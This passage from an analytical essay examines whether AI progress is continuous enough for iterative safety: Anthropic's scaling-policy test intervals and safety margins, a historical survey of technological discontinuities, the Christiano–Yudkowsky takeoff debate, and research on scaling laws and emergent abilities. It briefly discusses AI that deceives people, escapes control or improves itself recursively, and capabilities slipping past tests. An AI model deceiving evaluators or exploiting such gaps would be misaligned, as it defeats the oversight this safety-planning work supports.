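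Anthropic cites the unpredictable changes as a reason to study the most capable models, since researchers who worked only with small models would miss problems that appear in large ones. It accepts that the same reasoning limits what researchers can learn from today's largest model about tomorrow's. It expects that some dangerous problems might arise only when AI understands its place in the world, can successfully deceive people or develops strategies that humans do not understand. It therefore warns against assuming that solutions to present problems will also solve future ones.

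Anthropic describes three kinds of scenario for how hard AI safety will be. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but a substantial scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than humans. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.

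If this is right, a good safety record is weak evidence about the most important question. Suppose someone thinks the optimistic scenario is four times as likely as the pessimistic one, and that early models would almost certainly behave well in both. By Bayes' rule, ten trouble-free releases leave the odds at four to one. The releases could change the odds only if good behavior were more likely in one scenario than in the other. They are more informative about intermediate scenarios, in which developers would presumably see some of their methods fail and could try to improve them.

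In response, Anthropic looks for other kinds of evidence, for example by studying the internal workings of models and developing techniques to detect deception. It also says it should act as though the pessimistic scenario may be true until it has enough evidence against that scenario.

A developer can learn from a model without releasing it, as Anthropic did with the first version of Claude. Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research first. By March 2023 it had begun to deploy Claude, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The delay gave Anthropic time to study the model without adding to the public race, although it couldn't yet learn how the public would use it.

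### How the Responsible Scaling Policy set its test intervals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the levels of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level matched certain dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever it became able to build models faster than it could put the required safeguards in place.

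To keep this promise, Anthropic had to notice when a model was approaching a dangerous level. Developers train models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time, so a model could pass the level between two tests. Anthropic committed to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without better training techniques. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch improvements from additional training and new tools.

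Anthropic combined these intervals with a safety margin, designing the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests would trigger at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic would test a model at 99 units and find nothing. The next test, at 396 units, would trigger, and the model could still grow by half before becoming dangerous. With a threefold margin, the tests would trigger only at 200 units. A model tested at 199 would pass, and the next test, at 796, would come too late. The scheme therefore works only if the margin is larger than the interval between tests.

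The calculation depends on an assumption very close to Google DeepMind's: as a developer adds effective compute, signs of a dangerous capability appear well before the capability itself. If a capability appeared at 500 units with no trace at 396, testing at every fourfold increase would not give a warning. Anthropic had written only six months earlier that large models can change suddenly.

Anthropic made some allowance for being wrong. If a model turned out to have passed the next safety level during training, the company would lock down access to its weights, and senior staff would decide whether the danger was serious enough to justify deleting them. Anthropic would then revise the policy, for example by testing more often. It also said that higher levels might require tests at every doubling of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, the model's effective compute could then still triple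 after the latest possible warning.

The policy also addressed the learning lag. For models at the third safety level, Anthropic promised to promptly fix any newly discovered vulnerability that could enable catastrophic harm, for example within half the time in which such harm could realistically occur. This is the right comparison for the timing condition, which depends on whether the correction comes before the damage. But Anthropic measured the time from when someone told the company about the vulnerability, which leaves out the time it takes to discover one.

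By May 2025 Anthropic had changed the schedule. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required comprehensive testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute on relevant tests, or once six months of improved training and prompting methods had accumulated. Anthropic used calendar time for the second trigger because it had no better way to estimate how much such methods add.

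This brought back the assumption that Google DeepMind had avoided, because a six-month interval is safe only if capabilities don't change too much in that time. Anthropic also only had to show that, barring surprising advances in widely accessible methods of improving a model, the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold. Its scheme, like Google DeepMind's, therefore didn't cover a surprising technique from outside the company.

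### Risk and capability

Even smooth gains in capability would not be enough for such a scheme if the danger rose suddenly. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, acknowledges this in *The Checklist* (2024), a personal account of what the company needs to achieve. His plan assumes that "risk levels and capability levels track each other in a relatively predictable way". He expects the first AI that could replace humans in all remote work to need the precautions of Anthropic's fourth safety level, and the first substantially superhuman AI to need those of the fifth. He adds that nothing guarantees this, because Anthropic defines the levels by the protection a model needs, not by its capability.

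Bowman thinks Anthropic can tolerate some risk of misaligned behaviour early on, because it would probably notice the problem before a global catastrophe. Once AI is broadly superhuman, he thinks developers are unlikely to recover from major errors. Between these periods, he expects AI to do much of the safety research. He thinks this phase will probably begin gradually but "may end abruptly" if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Anthropic could therefore spend several years learning from mistakes it can correct, then have little warning that it can no longer correct them.

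*The Checklist* expresses the hope that better forecasts will move the design of safety margins "from guesswork to reasonably confident science". The sixfold margin was a reasonable precaution, but its size is therefore not evidence that warning signs of dangerous capabilities will appear that far ahead.

### What changed in version 3.0

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy and assessed how the old one had worked. It considered the safeguards for the third safety level, in force since May 2025, a success. They had proved feasible at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

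The capability thresholds had worked less well, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. In its main example, biological risk, its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic could therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

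For that kind of study, the learning lag was longer than the interval between models. Anthropic describes models approaching a threshold, followed by a period in which nobody could say with confidence whether they had crossed it. It does not attribute the longer lag to a sudden jump. The original calculation did not allow for a period of uncertainty, because it assumed that a test would either trigger or not.

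Gradual progress may even make this problem worse. A slow approach to a threshold gives a developer time to prepare but, unlike a sudden jump, no clear moment at which to act. Anthropic responded to the uncertainty by applying the stronger safeguards, but it found it harder to persuade the rest of the industry or governments to act, because its own doubts weakened its case.

The most controversial change was to the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, summarises the original commitment as a pause in development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer makes this promise unconditionally. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should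 do, and says that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations on its own. Some of its commitments apply if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The goals in Anthropic's new safety roadmaps are public but not binding, and the company will grade its own progress towards them.

Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

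This argument has some merit. A pause at one company lengthens the time between its own models, but other companies keep releasing theirs. The first version of the policy already had an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe. But under the old promise, if Anthropic's safeguards were late, its next model would have to wait for them. Without that promise, whether Anthropic has time to learn depends more on how fast its competitors move, and so on progress being gradual enough without anyone deciding to slow it down.

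Version 3.0 also changes how Anthropic intends to judge risk. The company says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make strong arguments that their systems are safe. Anthropic will publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports will cover models it uses only internally if they could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, or if it deploys them for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

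Under one threshold in Anthropic's policy, AI research counts as dramatically accelerated once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic warns that other threats could then develop very quickly. A report every six months would then cover what used to be a year of progress, so the reports would become less timely as they became more important. Anthropic has been able to change the policy quickly, however. Its changelog lists four further versions between April and July 2026, the latest being version 3.4.

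The table compares these positions with OpenAI's. It lists Bowman separately because he was not writing on behalf of the company.

| Developer | What it assumes to be continuous | Evidence it offers | Exceptions it states |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The usefulness of successive AI systems | Steady growth in the usefulness of past models, and later some figures on task length and cost | Lessons from earlier models are not definitive; the final stages could be fast; superintelligence might arrive at an unprecedented speed |
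| Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | General capabilities relative to computation, research effort and data | The history of technology, scaling studies, the rarity of very large jumps on single tasks, and the weakness of arguments for future jumps | Progress in calendar time; a new paradigm; possibly a new training method; techniques that outsiders discover |
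| Anthropic, in its *Core views* | Overall improvement with data, computation and better algorithms | Scaling laws | Sudden changes in large models; problems that appear only in very advanced AI |
| Anthropic, in the first Responsible Scaling Policy | Dangerous capabilities relative to effective compute, closely enough for tests to give early warning | A safety margin larger than the interval between tests, which is a precaution and not evidence of continuity | A model might pass a safety level during training; higher levels might need more frequent tests |
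| Sam Bowman of Anthropic, in *The Checklist* | Risk relative to capability | None; he states it as an assumption | The link between risk and capability is not guaranteed; the phase of AI-assisted research may end abruptly |

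## How often technologies have jumped in the past

Google DeepMind claims that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. It bases this claim on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of technologies from pyramids to chess programs. Katja Grace and three colleagues were its main authors, and most of the findings date from a large update in 2020.

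### How the survey measured jumps

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. Some came from questions it asked on Facebook and Quora, others from image searches for abrupt graphs. It also offered a bounty of $50 to $500 for a strong example, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each suggestion it pursued, AI Impacts looked for measures that people would naturally care about and that had usable historical records. It skipped measures that might jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

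AI Impacts measures a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. One example is the record speed for carrying passengers across the Atlantic. In AI Impacts' data, the fastest liner averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and about 26 knots in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber across nonstop at 106 knots. Their gain of 80 knots equalled about 360 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the almost ten years since the last record gives a discontinuity of 351 years.

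This calculation assumes that speed had been rising by a fixed amount each year. If it had risen by a fixed percentage, about 1.3% a year, the same flight would be a discontinuity of about 100 years. The choice of curve matters even more for the Great Eastern, an 1858 steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity of around 400 years if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years on a steeper curve that fits the earlier data on warships better.

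Because these choices matter so much, a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend. AI Impacts calls the jumps that passed this test "robust".

| Result for the 38 trends | Jumps of at least 10 years | Jumps of at least 100 years | Robust jumps of at least 10 years | Robust jumps of at least 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
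| Total number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |

Ten events produced the fourteen largest robust jumps, since one event can affect several trends. The events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Grace (2020), the survey's lead author, concluded that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common". Google DeepMind's claim that they are rare is therefore a fair reading of the survey.

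### Rare by which count

About a third of the trends had a robust jump of at least a hundred years. On average, such jumps occurred in 0.1% of years and made up 1.4% of new data points, but they accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

These rates give very different results for a developer that releases fifty models in ten years. The chance of at least one large jump is about 1% at a rate of 0.1% a year, but about 50% at a rate of 1.4% for each new model. Neither number is a forecast for AI, but the per-year rate is probably the worse guide, because many of AI Impacts' trends include centuries with hardly any recorded progress, whereas AI companies set several records a year.

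AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump, because it looked for cases that seemed sudden. A random sample would presumably contain fewer jumps. But AI isn't a random choice of technology either, as people study whether it will progress gradually because they suspect it might not. The selected sample may therefore be a better comparison than a random one, although many of the people who suggested cases had hindsight.

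Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. If AI followed this pattern, a developer that had just been through a jump would have less time to prepare for the next step than its experience suggested.

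AI Impacts' method can understate changes of this kind. After two unusually fast results in a row, AI Impacts generally treats the faster rate as the new trend, so later results at that rate don't count as jumps. Land speed records rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year and later by 164, but AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years when it compared them with average progress over the whole period.

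### Why progress might be smooth

Technologies that many people work on usually have many parts, and improvements to different parts average out, which is one reason to expect smooth progress. Suppose a system's score is the average of its parts' scores, and each part has a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough that raises its score by 50 points. A system with only one part would gain five points a year on average, but in jumps of 50 points, each equal to ten years of average progress. A system with 100 independent parts would also average five points a year, but in most years it would gain between 3.5 and 6.5. It would gain 50 points in one year only if all 100 parts had breakthroughs that year, which has a one in 10^100 chance.

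Bottlenecks also limit sudden progress. Suppose a job has ten stages that each take an hour, and engineers find a way to do one of them in a minute. The whole job now takes 541 minutes instead of 600, so a sixtyfold improvement in one stage makes the job only 11% faster.

But bottlenecks can also cause a jump. If the engineers improve nine stages in this way, the job takes 69 minutes, nearly all of it in the remaining stage. Improving that stage too cuts the total to 10 minutes, making the job almost seven times as fast in a single step. The record flight of 1919 followed this pattern. Aeroplanes could match the speed of the fastest liners in the early years of flight, but none could fly far enough to cross the ocean. They kept getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the transatlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles, when all of those gains showed up in the record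 at once.

AI Impacts' data give some support to the idea that people's effort makes progress smoother. Sixteen measures of features that are useful but not a product's main purpose, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six measures closer to a product's overall performance averaged only 0.3, and none had a jump of a hundred years. But six is a small sample. Even if each had a three-in-eight chance of such a jump, the rate among AI Impacts' technical measures, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the six had one.

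The Atlantic records also suggest this. Between 1841 and 1909, when shipping companies competed for a prestigious speed title, AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in passenger speed, equal to just ten years of progress at the previous rate. Larger ones came in the age of flight, when fewer people seem to have cared about the record. The evidence for averaging is more mixed. Grace finds it intuitive that trends with more parts would be smoother, but notes that eight trends related to basic physics, which might be expected to have few parts, were not especially jumpy.

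### Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would already transform the world, producing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as AGI would. The final step to AGI would be small compared with these earlier changes.

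The atomic bomb looks like a counterexample. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to about twice the power of TNT per unit of weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, most physicists did not consider such a weapon plausible until about 1939, and the United States built one within a few years at enormous cost. Nobody built a slightly worse atomic bomb first. If a project clearly needs a huge investment to work at all, people have little reason to spend a small amount on it each year, so they may not produce the inferior versions that Christiano expects.

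Christiano's argument is stronger if cost is the right measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for TNT, both in 2014 dollars. The comparison is rough and leaves out the other parts of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. In that sense, conventional explosives were the slightly worse version in Christiano's argument. The similar cost would do little to reassure a safety planner, though, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city.

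### Yudkowsky's case for sudden jumps

In 2008 Yudkowsky made the case for sudden progress in a series of essays and a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. MinibearRex (2012), in a short summary on the forum LessWrong, gives three of his mechanisms:

- *Cascades*: one development makes further developments possible.
- *Cycles*: completing a process causes it to happen more often.
- *Insight*: a single piece of knowledge makes many other problems easier.

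All of these weaken the averaging argument, which depends on each part improving independently. In the example with 100 parts, an insight that produced a breakthrough in every part at once would raise the score by 50 points in a year, the same jump as in a system with one part.

Yudkowsky's main example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is the human brain. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their genetic material and their lineages split only a few million years ago, yet their abilities differ greatly. He guesses that one improvement led to another, starting with the ability to model other individuals, which improved our ancestors' ability to model themselves.

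Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that made humans powerful, such as developing technology, whereas AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can. On this view, human abilities jumped for the same reason as measures that had received little attention in AI Impacts' survey. The reply is convincing for skills that customers pay for, but less so for dangerous skills that hardly anyone is trying to develop, since these might also improve as a side effect.

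Yudkowsky thought that recursion, in which AI improves its own design, would be even more powerful. *Sustained Strong Recursion* compares technologies without it to someone who buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest each year instead of reinvesting it. In *Hard Takeoff*, he expected a discontinuity once an AI understood how to do AI theory as human researchers do. In 2013 he restated the argument in economic terms, as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much an AI improves when it applies its better thinking to designing AI.

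Readers doubted that these returns would be large. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one argued that the chipmaker Intel would hardly slow down if it had to design its chips on older computers. If so, Intel's own faster chips contribute little to the design of the next ones. Another participant, answering Hanson, accepted that most AIs would not improve explosively, because a system that improves itself can stall if its gains are flat or bounded. In the comments on *Recursion, Magic*, a reader asked for evidence that insight helps much with understanding and creating intelligence, since recursion would be weak if it did not.

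These objections make explosive progress less certain without ruling it out. Intel's engineers do much of the thinking themselves, so the example is weak evidence about a technology that could replace them. Christiano's argument also doesn't depend on progress being slow. When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the dispute, they discussed the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky objected to the phrase because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to be further in the future.

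### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

Yudkowsky often used nuclear physics as an analogy, but the survey's nuclear example doesn't settle his dispute with Christiano. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that his analogy concerns a single nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. This is unrelated to the jump in the power of bombs. AI Impacts compared successive record-holders, such as one explosive with the next, so its count can't show how often a single system's behavior suddenly changes. None of its 38 trends involved a technology that could do the research needed to improve itself.

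If such a technology counts as a new kind of thing, the survey's base rate may not apply to it. This objection has limits. Almost any technology is new in some respect, so people could use the objection to dismiss any historical evidence they disliked. It is strongest when someone can name a difference that would change the rate of jumps, which makes AI that automates AI research a good candidate, but not a somewhat larger language model.

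Only two of the trends came from AI, and neither had a ten-year discontinuity. AlexNet, an important image-recognition system from 2012, was a few years ahead of its trend, but AI Impacts had only two earlier years of competition results to compare it with. Chess programs' ratings rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 program stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

A ten-year threshold is also very high for a fast-moving field. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every five months, as in the rough calculation from OpenAI's figures. Two years of progress arriving at once would multiply that length by 28, for example from one hour to more than a day of work. A developer's safeguards might well fail after such a jump, but AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. The absence of ten-year jumps is therefore weak evidence that AI's steps will be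 small enough for developers to recover from.

Smooth measures don't guarantee smooth effects, either. Penicillin didn't put the decline in American syphilis deaths ten years ahead of its earlier trend, partly because an effective but unpleasant treatment already existed. Penicillin seems to have been much less unpleasant to take, but death rates largely don't reflect that improvement. In other cases, the measure jumped but the effects were modest. The steamship Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

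### What a low rate of jumps can justify

If large jumps are rare and most failures are recoverable, iterative deployment is a reasonable way to find and fix ordinary faults, and Google DeepMind's plan to prepare only for the next several increases in scale makes sense.

An irrecoverable jump is different because the developer has to avoid it at every step. CeSIA's textbook warns that in a fast takeoff people might get only one chance to make AI safe. For the total chance of an irrecoverable jump to stay below 1% over fifty steps, the chance at each step has to be below about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a researcher would need to observe about 15,000 comparable steps without such a jump.

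Not every large jump would be irrecoverable. AI Impacts' rate of 1.4% per new data point would meet the target if one in a hundred large jumps were, but the risk would be seven times too high if one in ten were. The survey doesn't measure this proportion, so a developer has to justify an estimate separately, based on what a more capable system could do and whether anyone could stop it.

Developers can also look for signs of particular jumps instead of relying on the average rate. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than the aircraft of the 1950s. Once rockets had enough range, they were bound to break the speed record for delivering weapons across the ocean by a huge margin, and in 1957 a Soviet missile did so. Grace thinks someone who followed the speeds of both rockets and aircraft could plausibly have predicted the jump, even though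 earlier records showed no sign of it.

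## What scaling studies and benchmark scores show

Besides counting past jumps, developers of language models can train small models, measure them and extrapolate to the large model they plan to build next. If such forecasts worked for every capability, a developer would know roughly how much more capable its next model would be before training it. Google DeepMind uses this kind of evidence to support two of its four supporting claims: that general capabilities tend not to jump, and that models almost never go from chance to over 90% on a single task in one increase of scale.

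### Scaling laws and average scores

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss measures how badly it does this. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, so a model that is certain and right has a loss of zero. Scaling laws relate the average loss to the computation that went into training. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from the form

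L(C) = E + λ · C^(−η)

where C is the computation, E is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and researchers fit λ and η to small models. If η were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11% of the avoidable loss. Curves like this have held over more than seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million), as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*.

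Loss alone is a poor guide to danger, because nobody knows in advance at what loss a model will be able to write a working computer virus. Gadre and colleagues therefore also used loss to predict test results. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text, and found that the average error on 17 tests fell smoothly as loss fell. Using smaller models, they predicted, to within one percentage point, the average error of a model trained with 20 times as much computation.

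Single tests were much harder to predict than averages. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the forecasts missed the actual error rate by about 80% for two of the three collections of text, as a forecast of 72% would if the true rate were 40%. Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 tests each miss independently by about 20%, the forecast for their average will typically miss by about 5%.

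The choice of tests also made forecasting easier. Gadre and colleagues kept only tests on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had scored ten points above chance. This reduces noise but also excludes tests of abilities that small models lack. The team reports that including such tests does not invalidate its results. The forecasts also depended heavily on the model that used the most compute among those they were based on. Without it, the relative error of the best forecast rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

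Google DeepMind cites two other studies for the same claim. One of them, Owen (2024), found that total scores on two broad collections of tests could be predicted across a tenfold increase in computation, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That rules out the most extreme surprises, but a model forecast to score 50% could still score anywhere from 30% to 70%. Owen also found that performance on individual tasks was often unpredictable even when the total score was predictable.

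*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed the scores of 77 existing models, from 21 families, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single component, roughly a weighted average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three components accounted for about 97%. Within each family, the main component rose in proportion to the logarithm of training computation. Google DeepMind describes this rise as smooth across five orders of magnitude and takes it as a sign that something like general competence also rises smoothly.

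These studies are good evidence about computation and data, but approximate continuity also concerns research effort, which none of them measures. If a new training method suddenly made models much better, a defender of the assumption could say that research effort had risen by an equivalent amount, and nobody could show otherwise without an independent measure of effort. Ruan and colleagues found that model families differ widely in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. A developer that switches to a better training recipe can therefore depart from its old curve, even if each recipe's curve is smooth.

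### Abilities that smaller models lack

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of emergent abilities. On three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern but needed 68 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models with around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

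In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason and proposed training a model of a different design. Google's PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters without this redesign. Someone who had relied on the earlier diagnosis would have expected larger models of the same kind to keep failing.

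Emergence can also apply to techniques. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped with mathematical word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. A developer that tried the technique only on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it was useless for larger ones.

Wei and colleagues also point out that the model size at which an ability appears can change, since better training data can give a smaller model the same ability. This matters for thresholds like the one Anthropic used, which treat a given amount of effective compute as the point of danger. That point may shift while the developer is measuring how far its model is from it.

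### How a smooth improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Their explanation starts from a smooth scaling law. As loss falls, the probability p that a model gets any one token right rises smoothly. But many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has n tokens and errors are independent, the chance of success is

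accuracy = p^n

and this can stay near zero for a long time before rising steeply. The table gives the figures for an answer of ten tokens.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

When a model's accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the average number of errors in a ten-token answer falls modestly, from 2 to 0.5, but the share of answers that are entirely correct rises from 11% to 60%. Multiple-choice tests can also distort progress. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 24% and a wrong one 26% scores nothing on that question, but a tiny improvement that reverses the order earns full marks.

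Small tests also make progress look more sudden than it is. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly would most likely get every question wrong in a test of 100, and researchers would record that it lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Every model scored above chance when they generated more test questions. They also found that performance improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers.

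The 2023 paper "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed examples of emergent abilities, meaning abilities that appear suddenly as models grow. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. On tasks where Google's LaMDA models seemed to jump, the jump disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

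Ruan and colleagues give another reason to doubt that abilities appear in sudden jumps. Earlier researchers often had only about five models spread over many orders of magnitude in scale, and a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump when nobody has measured its middle. Ruan and colleagues tested many more models on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They found smooth S-shaped curves, and they could often predict where stronger models would start to succeed using only data from weaker ones. They published their formulas in May 2024, and the forecasts also held for models released over the next four months, including one with 405 billion parameters.

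The result is impressive, but a developer could not have used it in quite the way a safety plan requires. The forecasts relied on a model's scores on other tests, which a developer doesn't have before training and would also have to predict. Forecasts that used only training computation were much worse. The method also requires some models that perform slightly above chance on the task in question, so it is of little use for predicting an ability that no model has shown any sign of yet.

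### Jumps that survive a change of measure

Later experiments showed that the choice of measure does not fully explain sudden improvements. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-examined performance on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions, using the Brier score and the probability that models gave to the correct answer. Under both measures, performance stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then began to improve. Loss is fairly predictable, so a developer that knew this value could work out when to expect the ability. But people usually learn the value by training a model whose loss is already below it.

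*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes another obstacle to prediction, chance variation between training runs. Researchers repeatedly trained small models to add numbers, using different random seeds, which determine chance features such as a model's starting parameters. Some runs did well, others did badly, and few fell in between. These clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any one token of the answer.

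An average over many such runs can rise smoothly even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. If 20% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a graph of the average might look gradual. But a company that trains one very large model sees only one result. It may find an ability well before the average run would have it, or find it missing in one model and fully developed in the next.

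By November 2026 the dispute had narrowed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some of the reported jumps, because researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and inside models during training. Researchers don't yet know which of these reflect a real change in how a model works.

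The dispute over measures matters less for safety than it first appears, because a partly correct answer is often useless. An attacker who needs a ten-part command to be exactly right gains little from a model that makes two mistakes, but a great deal from one that usually makes none. The all-or-nothing score measures whether the model can meet the attacker's need, and the smooth score measures progress towards that point. Google DeepMind concedes that for general capabilities people often care about the all-or-nothing measure, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict this from the smooth one. It adds that the search for smooth measures may involve hindsight, since researchers tend to find them only after they have seen the jump.

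The smooth measure is still useful as a warning if a developer knows which one to watch. In the example with ten tokens, a developer that counted wrong tokens would see the average fall from five to two while the rate of complete success rose only from 0.1% to 11%, and would have good reason to prepare. For complicated plans, however, a developer may not know how to count the mistakes. Google DeepMind notes that there is no straightforward alternative measure even for computer code, which either passes its tests or fails.

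### How rare near-total jumps are

Google DeepMind searched the literature for jumps in performance from chance to over 90% and found only a few, two of which it names. GPT-3 made such a jump on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems. GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, in which a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Hindsight Neglect was deliberately unusual, since it came from a competition for tasks that larger models do worse on. Most other reported jumps were smaller than 50 percentage points.

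Both jumps took at least roughly a tenfold increase in training computation. Google DeepMind says that increases of that size between one leading model and the next are rare, though they have happened. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by increasing computation in smaller steps. A developer that tested at every doubling would get three chances to see the ability partly formed during a tenfold increase. It would get one or two if it tested at every fourfold increase, which was Anthropic's original interval.

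But jumps that are rare on each task can still be common for each model. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 1% chance of a near-total jump on any given task. Over 200 tasks, about the size of BIG-Bench, a developer should expect two such jumps per release on average. If only ten of the tasks were dangerous, and jumps on them were independent, the chance of at least one dangerous jump would be about 10% per release. Google DeepMind's condition about the frequency of surprises therefore depends on how many capabilities it needs to worry about, which its literature search can't settle.

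### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasting methods have continued to improve, including on single tasks, where the earlier studies were weakest. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks but levels off or gets worse on others, and they argue that no simple family of curves fits them all. They therefore replaced the usual formula with a neural network that extrapolates a model's results from its earlier ones. Their method predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve. But safety planners also need to know the size of the largest errors, and an average of 2% could include 63 nearly perfect forecasts and three that were each wrong by more than 40 percentage points.

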